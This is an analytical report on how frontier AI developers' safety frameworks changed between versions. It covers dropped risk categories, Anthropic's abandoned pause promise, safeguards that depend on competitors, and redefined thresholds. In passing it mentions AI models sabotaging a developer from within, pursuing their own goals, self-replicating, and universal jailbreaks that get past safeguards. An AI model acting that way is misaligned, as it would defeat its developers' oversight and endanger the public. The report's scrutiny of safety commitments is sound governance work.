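| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Listed in the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Yes |
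| Replication and long-range autonomy | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research categories | Partly |
| Low and Medium levels | Used | Removed | Yes |
| Dangers not yet identified | Standing search | Periodic review of categories | No |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective compute | Only if forecasts justify them | No |
| Distilled, fine-tuned and quantised models | No exemption | Ordinarily exempt | No |
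| Outside access and audits | Promised | At OpenAI's discretion | No |

OpenAI listed the changes most likely to make the news and left out most of the rest. Its description of replication was also easy to misread. In the changelog, OpenAI listed replication among the new research categories without mentioning that the beta had tracked it, although a box earlier in the document explained this. Axios then reported that OpenAI was "adding new categories" for models that could self-replicate.

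The omissions go beyond this table. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two versions and classed 30 of them as weakening or removing a commitment. OpenAI fully identified 18 of the 42 in its changelog and announcement. These counts are less certain than the omissions above, which readers can check against the two documents, because a language model did much of the initial classification and Zhu reviewed part of it.

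### Anthropic's list of possible dangers

Anthropic once had something similar to OpenAI's research categories. In version 2.2 of its policy, it promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2, its baseline, but for which it couldn't yet define a threshold. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, from 24 February 2026. Zhu found no replacement for it, and no mention of the removal in Anthropic's long explanation of the new version.

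With the list dropped, Anthropic no longer has to publicly name dangers it suspects but can't yet define, so outsiders will find it harder to notice if the company stops investigating one. The change did not remove any existing threshold from the policy.

### Narrowing or change of focus?

A developer may have good reasons to remove a risk from its framework. A short list of risks that staff take seriously could protect people better than a long one they ignore, and another team may be better able to handle some risks. Outsiders can test these reasons by checking whether the developer moved the risk to another named policy and whether that policy binds the developer.

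OpenAI said in its announcement that it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), its restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations into misuse. But the Model Spec guides what a model does in conversation, the restrictions bind customers, and the investigations cover how people use OpenAI's products. None of them requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is or to hold back one that scores too high. The change therefore narrowed the framework, even though OpenAI announced it openly.

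The nuclear change was milder because the risk stayed in the framework and OpenAI said it would strengthen safeguards, in consultation with the US government, if a model showed dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's list fails the first question of the test because the company did not say what happened to the promise.

Other developers have added the risk that OpenAI dropped. Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, on 22 September 2025. On 2 March 2026, six days after releasing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic added "nascent risk tiers" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it had issued shortly before California's law took effect.

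The EU's Code of Practice is probably a major reason for this. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and Google and Anthropic have both signed it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the same four risks in a sample framework for developers. The EU requirement was not inevitable, since Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some Members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft that had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

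OpenAI also signed the Code, and it has partly restored its coverage of persuasion. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document serves as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its EU framework. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, but the EU can fine a developer that fails to manage that risk. The Preparedness Framework still omits persuasion and the rule that would have kept a highly persuasive model off the market.

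## Turning promises to stop into conditions and discretion

A developer can weaken its commitment by changing what it promises to do when a model crosses a capability threshold, even if it keeps the same risks, tests and thresholds. Instead of promising to stop, it might say that it will stop only if its competitors do, or that its executives will decide. The main example is Anthropic's promise to pause, which it made in 2023, qualified in 2024 and dropped in February 2026.

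### From "will" to "may"

A developer can weaken a promise by changing only its verb. Replacing "will" with "may" removes the promise altogether, while phrases such as "we aim to", "we expect to" and "we will strive to" weaken it less. If a company writes "we aim to have safeguards in place before release", it can release without them and not break the commitment, as long as it tried. Zhu ranked wordings from "must" down to "may" to judge whether a revised commitment had become weaker. He put plain statements of practice, such as "we test our models", in the top rank because readers of a policy take them as standing promises.

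A condition can weaken a promise as much as a weaker verb can. A company that writes "we will pause if all our competitors do" has used a firm verb, but it would rarely have to pause. A developer can also keep a firm rule but let its executives decide when an alternative is good enough. The word "may" weakens a framework most in an exception, because "we may lower our safeguards if a rival has none" qualifies every "will" that the exception covers.

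### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised in bold type to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures for them.

Anthropic also set out how a pause would work. The company would test for warning signs each time a model's effective compute quadrupled, using tests that were supposed to trigger before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, Anthropic could write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security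 measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said it would measure a model's risk against a baseline that left out other companies' models, so that a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. The aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom". Version 1.0 made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments and, as far as possible, making its case in public.

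Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), from October 2024, opens just as firmly, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But it added other options for Anthropic to try before a pause, and these were still in place in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) could approve interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. These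 measures could be faster or simpler than the ASL-3 safeguards but had to provide the same level of assurance.

If interim measures weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it said this "should rarely be necessary". It also promised to pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. Training could then continue even if the separate standard for releasing models wasn't ready.

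Interim measures make sense when they protect people as well as the planned ones would. But the two people who would judge this also ran Anthropic or its safety policy, and rejecting a measure could mean withdrawing a product. The company required them to share their plan with the board but not to get its approval.

The other important change was in a footnote that widened the exception for competitors, as Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In the second version, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, and could apply to an ordinary competitor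 with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0, which it reprinted in later versions, describes the update as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It does not mention that the update made this commitment depend partly on other companies.

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic removed another possible reason to pause. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below it, but replaced this with a general promise to reconsider its thresholds when it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the models that needed them, which is how the old policy was supposed to work.

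### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic split its old commitments into a plan for itself, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

The two lists, which appear side by side in a table, are close for the less advanced of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them, and it expects these to meet the standard it recommends for everyone. The lists differ most at the threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, would become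 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It also recommends that the developer show that insiders, up to the chief executive, could not misuse the model, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

Anthropic's plan for the same threshold includes ambitious security research, keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. These could all make a model safer, but the plan mostly describes work to be done rather than the result set out in the industry recommendations. Anthropic could do all of it, fall short of that result and still be following its policy.

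In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the threshold for compressing AI progress.

In the first case, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

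In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

In a third case, where a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic says it will make a "significant effort" to match it but does not promise a delay.

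Neither promise to delay covers a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the new policy. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so doubt makes a delay less likely. Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement. The appendix was still in the contents list of version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in April.

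Anthropic added several things in place of the pause:

- **Risk Reports**, every three to six months, on the dangers of all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress.
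- **External review** of a Risk Report when it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticism.

If Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and it goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must also publicly compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Version 2 would have required a similar public disclosure if Anthropic had used the exception for competitors.

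| | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures; if they fall short, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models | No general promise to pause |
| Effect of competitors | None, except in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals are safe |
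| If Anthropic goes ahead anyway | Consult governments and make a public case | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation | Explain why in a Risk Report, sometimes with board approval |

### Anthropic's reasons, checked against the earlier versions

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

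Version 2 of Anthropic's policy already addressed the danger of falling behind rivals. Anthropic could lower its safeguards once a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The new policy also lets Anthropic pass a threshold first, as long as it does not have a significant lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi considered this one of the most important differences. The danger of falling behind is real and explains why a company would want an exception, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic needed a broader one before anyone had triggered the first.

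Anthropic gave three more reasons in its announcement. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. By the time longer studies finished, stronger models were available.

The old policy still worked inside the company despite this. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic says it did take such precautions, but complains that an uncertain result is a poor way to persuade other companies and governments to act. That is a good reason to doubt that thresholds will create a consensus, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own response to them.

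The second was that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt others to act, and by February 2026 that looked unlikely. But the pause promised in version 1.0 did not depend on regulation.

Anthropic's third reason was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". But in the new policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic had never defined in detail. SL5 might still have become relevant, because Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that the most advanced threshold for AI research could require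 more than ASL-4. Even so, Anthropic had foreseen the difficulty in 2023, when it wrote in version 1.0 that higher levels might require research breakthroughs and that it would pause if it couldn't meet them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, also argued that the old policy distorted the company's judgement of risk. As Williams and Freund explain it, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is probably the strongest argument for the change. Under such a rule, a company may assess its models less honestly, and outsiders who trust its assessments may be worse off than with no rule.

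The new policy reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and that decision can trigger external review or one of the promises to delay. A company could also solve the problem by keeping the burdensome rule and letting someone else decide whether it applies.

Karnofsky's other argument, as thezvi summarises it, is that companies don't know enough in advance to choose binding commitments wisely. Anthropic knew this in 2023, when it compared its policy to "building the airplane while flying it". It committed then to define each safety level before it was needed, and to pause training at that point if it hadn't. Anthropic treated its ignorance as a reason to stop and learn more, while Karnofsky treats it as a reason not to promise to stop. Which of them is right depends mostly on whether a pause by one company would make anyone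 safer, and the earlier texts can't settle that.

### How people received it

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

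They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and a real pause would have been a credible warning. A report that calls the risk too high and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. They worried less about this than others did, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also noted that Anthropic mostly reports on itself, and argued that if the real problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation than it has.

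Their case for honesty depends on their prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. If there was a fair chance that it would have, the promise had some value, and giving it up was a greater loss than they acknowledge. No one outside the company can test the prediction now. They also say the commitment was already conditional, which lowers its value whether or not they are right about the pause.

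Chris Painter of METR said that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He liked the change's emphasis on public reporting, but feared that without a clear threshold for halting, the danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

thezvi collected the most critical responses and shared many of them. He praised Anthropic for admitting early that it would not keep the promise, and thought that holding to an unworkable rule just because the company had made it would be a mistake. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that Anthropic should bear the cost of breaking it.

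The critics' main evidence is what Anthropic's employees used to say about the policy. When someone complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence from version 1.0. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

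Hubinger later replied that he had only claimed the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that critics had taken that quotation out of context. But he accepted their larger point, writing that much of version 1.0 and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

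The texts mostly support the critics on version 1.0. Anthropic put its promise in bold, limited the exception for competitors to an extreme emergency, and said elsewhere that it was acting unilaterally. It always kept the right to revise the policy, with the board's approval and after consulting the trust, so nobody could reasonably have thought the promise was permanent. But it also told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, and replacing the pause with a plan and a set of recommendations was not incremental.

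Anthropic has a better defence for version 2, because the footnote on competitors warned readers who found it. But the opening sentence still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and that wording remained in May 2025. According to Thomas, staff had been able to see early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January of that year. By May, then, staff knew more about how firm the commitment was than people who relied on the opening sentence, although this was still only a discussion and a company has to be able to debate its policy in private.

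Anthropic explained its reasons for version 3.0 at length and made the main change clear. But by Zhu's strict count, the announcement did not fully identify about two-thirds of the material changes.

### Meta and xAI

Meta changed the outcome rather than the condition. Its first framework had three risk tiers, and the outcome for a model in the second-highest was "Do not release". Version 2, from 7 April 2026, changed this to "Deploy with mitigations".

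The difference may be smaller than it sounds. Under the earlier version, Meta was also supposed to add mitigations to such a model, and could release it once they had reduced the risk to the lowest tier. A careful developer might release the same model on the same day under either version. But the default has changed from withholding the model unless the mitigations work to assuming that they will. This weakens the text, and it matters most if Meta is unsure whether its mitigations are good enough.

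It also matters more for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the protections away. Anthropic made this point in 2023, warning that a dangerous model might never pass the company's release tests if the company published the weights.

However, Zhu found that Meta's revision as a whole strengthened 13 commitments, weakened, removed or relocated 11, and added 57 new ones. These counts suggest that the revision was not mainly a loosening, though they can't show whether 57 additions are worth more than one firm "Do not release".

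xAI published its framework as a draft in February 2025 and issued the first finished version on 20 August. The main change was in the verbs, which now let the company choose whether to do some of the things it had promised. Of the 34 material changes Zhu found between the two versions, 17 weakened or removed a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 7 were new. The next revision, in December, was small and mostly strengthened the text, but 24 of the 44 material changes in the June 2026 revision weakened it.

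Drafts are supposed to change, so not every difference between the February and August texts should count as a broken promise. But xAI published no explanation of the changes in any of these revisions, so readers had to compare the documents to find the new verbs. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, so it may have given the AI Office an explanation that the public can't see.

### Promises that depend on competitors

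Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their safeguards depend on what other developers do. They added these provisions between October 2024 and April 2025.

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards for the same kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

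Google DeepMind makes a similar allowance for marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. If a comparable model is on the market, a new one adds less danger, so weaker safeguards might seem acceptable. In version 2.0 of its framework, DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Similarly, the thresholds in Meta's first framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can't do if a rival's model already makes that catastrophe possible.

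These provisions cause problems when combined. Each is reasonable alone. For example, if a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, a company that withholds it may protect nobody and lose customers to a less careful rival.

Suppose, for example, that a developer releases a model that could do the work of a large AI research team, and that its security is so poor that a criminal group could steal the weights. OpenAI confirms this and lowers its own security requirement, though it stays somewhat above the first developer's. Google DeepMind then assesses a similar model and finds that it adds little danger, because two like it already exist. Anthropic is close behind with its own model. It has no significant lead, and it can't say that all its rivals have contained their risks, so neither of its promises to delay applies. Every company except the first has lowered its standards or gone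 ahead while still following its framework, and a fifth developer can now cite all four to justify doing the same.

The small increases can also add up. If five developers each raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, each could truthfully say its own share was small, but together they would have raised it by one percentage point.

The companies have some limits on how far this can go. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to, though this limit drops if that developer loosens its safeguards again. Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever others do, but it designed them mainly to keep people with modest resources from making weapons and to stop thieves not backed by a state. Both companies have also promised to explain themselves in public, so such a chain would at least be visible.

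Developers rarely know much about each other's safeguards, and the two companies treat that uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival's safeguards are missing before it can loosen its own, so its safeguards stay in place if it can't tell. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic must delay for its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are safe, so without that evidence it can go ahead. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's revision as a change of baseline. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to lower them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead.

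The same dependence could also raise standards. Anthropic has promised to make a "significant effort" to match a rival's better protection if the cost is similar, and Williams and Freund hope that other companies will copy this. But the upward push is weaker. One careful rival triggers only that effort, whereas one careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's provision or to release Anthropic from its promise to match its competitors. Anthropic will delay to match them only if all of the relevant ones are safe.

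A company could avoid most of this by measuring its models against something its competitors can't change. Anthropic did so in 2023, when it compared the risk of misuse with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. OpenAI still uses a fixed baseline to decide which risks to track, asking whether a harm would have been possible with the tools of 2021. It does not use that baseline to decide whether a rival's release lets it lower its safeguards.

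## Redefining thresholds and safeguard levels

A developer can weaken a promise by changing what its terms mean while leaving the wording unchanged. Suppose a company promises to protect any dangerous model with "Level 3 security". It could later decide that Level 3 no longer has to stop dishonest employees, or that a model must be more capable before it counts as dangerous. The company can still truthfully announce that it has met Level 3, but outsiders learn less from the announcement than they would have before.

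Raising a safeguard standard strengthens a framework because the company has to do more, but raising a capability threshold weakens it because fewer models reach the threshold, so the protections start later or not at all.

Many of the clearest examples come from Anthropic, partly because it documents its edits better than other developers do. It published a redline with version 2.2 of its policy and with each version from 3.1 to 3.4. But as Zhu points out, a redline shows every edit without indicating which ones matter or whether they make the policy stricter.

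### Which thieves ASL-3 has to stop

In Anthropic's first policy, "ASL-3" could mean a class of model or the protections such a model needed. Since version 2.0 (October 2024), it has meant only the protections. In the same revision, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards so that it could change its methods as it learned more.

Version 2.0 also stopped requiring Anthropic to protect models at ASL-2, the baseline level, against large-scale attacks or against people distilling copies of them. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that ASL-2 models had not reached a potentially harmful threshold. That makes sense if Anthropic has assigned each model to the right level, but ASL-2 now refers to a lower standard than before.

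The most awkwardly timed edit came on 14 May 2025, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee secretly working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, and all state-compromised insiders, however unskilled. Anthropic counts insiders as sophisticated if they have access to systems that process model weights, and these people are the best placed to steal a model.

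About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that one aim of the standard was to keep anyone from illicitly obtaining the weights. Someone who had last read the policy in early May would have assumed that this aim covered theft by most dishonest employees.

Anthropic called the edit a "minor revision" to a footnote and gave reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft. It thought employees who could steal a model hardly affected the risk because there were relatively few of them. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging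 the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about research is fairly convincing. The one about weapons has a gap, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. The number of potential thieves affects how likely that is but not how bad it would be. Anthropic could reply that an employee who did this would probably go to prison, and that defending against trusted staff is expensive and slows down research. Those are decent reasons to accept the risk, but not to call the change minor.

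Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework lowered the safeguard standard. Anthropic may have met the old standard too, but after the change it only had to claim that it met the new one.

### Security beyond ASL-3

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic listed it among the thresholds that would require protections beyond ASL-3.

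Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a similar threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a model crosses it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more of the ways people might use the model. Stronger security, roughly RAND's SL4, is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

The minimum Anthropic promises for such a model has therefore fallen from above ASL-3 to ASL-3. The old promise would have been hard to enforce because Anthropic had never specified the higher level in detail, but ignoring it would have been embarrassing.

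Version 3.0 changed the meaning of the levels again. Anthropic now uses "ASL" only for protections it already has in place. For future models, it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

If a safeguard level described whatever a company currently does, the company could never fail to meet it. Anthropic partly avoids this by promising to keep its ASL-3 measures equally or more robust over time. It requires its classifiers, which block dangerous questions and answers, to be at least as robust as the first ones it used. For security, it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls". An outside tester could in principle check whether the classifiers had become easier to get past, but the policy provides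 no comparable baseline for security.

### Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to apply ASL-3. In version 2.0 the same ability became a "checkpoint", which prompted more tests and faster work on safeguards but did not itself require ASL-3. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that this level of ability did not need ASL-3. The change made ASL-3 harder to trigger, but version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, which version 2.1 split in two. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

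Anthropic then found the lower threshold hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework had only one threshold for automated research, which was close to the old higher one.

This change was less serious than it looks. The lower threshold mainly required a written case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems with the opportunity to commit sabotage, and Anthropic says it will describe that risk in its regular Risk Reports. Anthropic must now write about the danger even if a model cannot match a junior researcher. The change did remove an earlier warning on the way to fully automated research, and Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that adding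 one might be sensible.

Version 3.0 defined the remaining threshold as the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic has since rewritten the definition twice.

The first rewrite, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), says a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could reach double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, as long as automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend could lead to even faster progress.

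Anthropic described this as a clearer definition that did not significantly change the policy's substance, although its changelog also mentions "some substantive changes". The most important change is to the baseline. Under version 3.0, Anthropic compared progress with a fixed period in the past, but since version 3.1 it has compared progress with an estimate of what would be happening now without AI's help. The new baseline is closer to what Anthropic wants to know, but nobody can observe it. A model crosses the threshold sooner than before if progress would have slowed without AI, and later if progress would have sped up anyway because companies were buying more computing power. The change therefore clarified the threshold without clearly raising or lowering it. Zhu traced all 61 commitments through this revision and found five material changes, classing four as weakening and one as new.

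Anthropic raised the threshold in version 3.4, from July 2026. Progress must now be double the pace expected without AI and also double the fastest pace Anthropic had observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. The trend must also be "likely" to lead to faster progress, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" do so.

Under version 3.1, a model could have crossed the threshold even if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, as long as AI tools were all that kept it from slowing much more. Anthropic said people had asked about this case. It says a model should not cross the threshold then, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, where AI speeds up the work of building better AI, and progress that isn't accelerating may continue as it is.

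That is a reasonable account of what Anthropic wants to detect, but a company that depended on AI to keep up its normal pace might already be letting it do most of the research, which would make the risk of sabotage high. Anthropic's separate sabotage threshold covers some of that risk. The research threshold matters more than the others because it also defines "highly capable" models, so raising it postpones the outside reviews and the commitments to delay that depend on that label.

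### The chemical and biological threshold

Version 3.3, from May 2026, made the higher of Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people such as a moderately resourced team with expert support make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new wording lowers the threshold by including weapons comparable to COVID-19. But it also raises the threshold by requiring that the model be able to stand in for one of the few hundred best specialists in the world, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could do the whole job from design to release.

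For example, suppose a model helped a well-funded team design a weapon much worse than COVID-19 in half the usual time, but the team still had to recruit a leading specialist for one stage. That model would probably have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. A model that could completely replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Models usually become helpful before they can replace anyone, so the change may delay the protections in practice, though the old threshold was also demanding because it required help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

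Under the new wording, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do using the best AI models of 2023. One clear advantage is that competitors can't shift this baseline by releasing dangerous models of their own.

### DeepMind's "historical rates"

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its framework was similar to Anthropic's. A model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached that level if it "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions.

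Zhu classes the change as a weakening because the number is missing, but dropping "can" may matter as much. Under version 2.0, a model could reach the level if it was able to speed up research, even if nobody had yet used it that way. Under version 3.0, the speed-up must already have happened. This is easier to verify, which may be what DeepMind meant by "sharpened", but safeguards attached to the level could come too late to serve their purpose.

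Version 3.0 made several other commitments less specific:

- In version 2.0, DeepMind would update a safety case, its written argument that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. In version 3.0 it "may" update one if it considers this necessary.
- Version 2.0 named three councils that oversaw the framework. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
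- Version 2.0 listed the information that DeepMind would use to monitor a model after release. Version 3.0 says only that it will monitor.

The change to the councils may only have spared DeepMind from editing the framework whenever it reorganised. The change to safety cases is more serious, because testing often reveals problems that the first version of a safety case did not address. If nobody has to update the safety case, it can become out of date and still count as complete.

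Zhu found that version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. In version 3.1, from April 2026, DeepMind strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11. This is one of the few revisions by any developer that strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

### One speed-up under five definitions

Suppose a developer measures AI progress at 2.1 times its 2020–2024 average pace, and AI tools caused the increase. One year then brings as much progress as 2.1 years did before.

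Because AI progress compounds, doubling its pace more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain, and at 2.1 times the pace, roughly a hundredfold gain.

The example also assumes that the average pace of progress was the same in 2018–2024 as in 2020–2024, and that progress without AI would now be at that pace. It assumes that the fastest sustained pace before AI began to help was 1.4 times the average, so the measured pace is only 1.5 times as fast as that. Finally, it assumes that the developer has not automated all of its researchers and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

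| Definition | Baseline | Measured speed-up | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | 2020–2024 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Historical rates" | 2.1 or 1.5, depending on the period | DeepMind decides |
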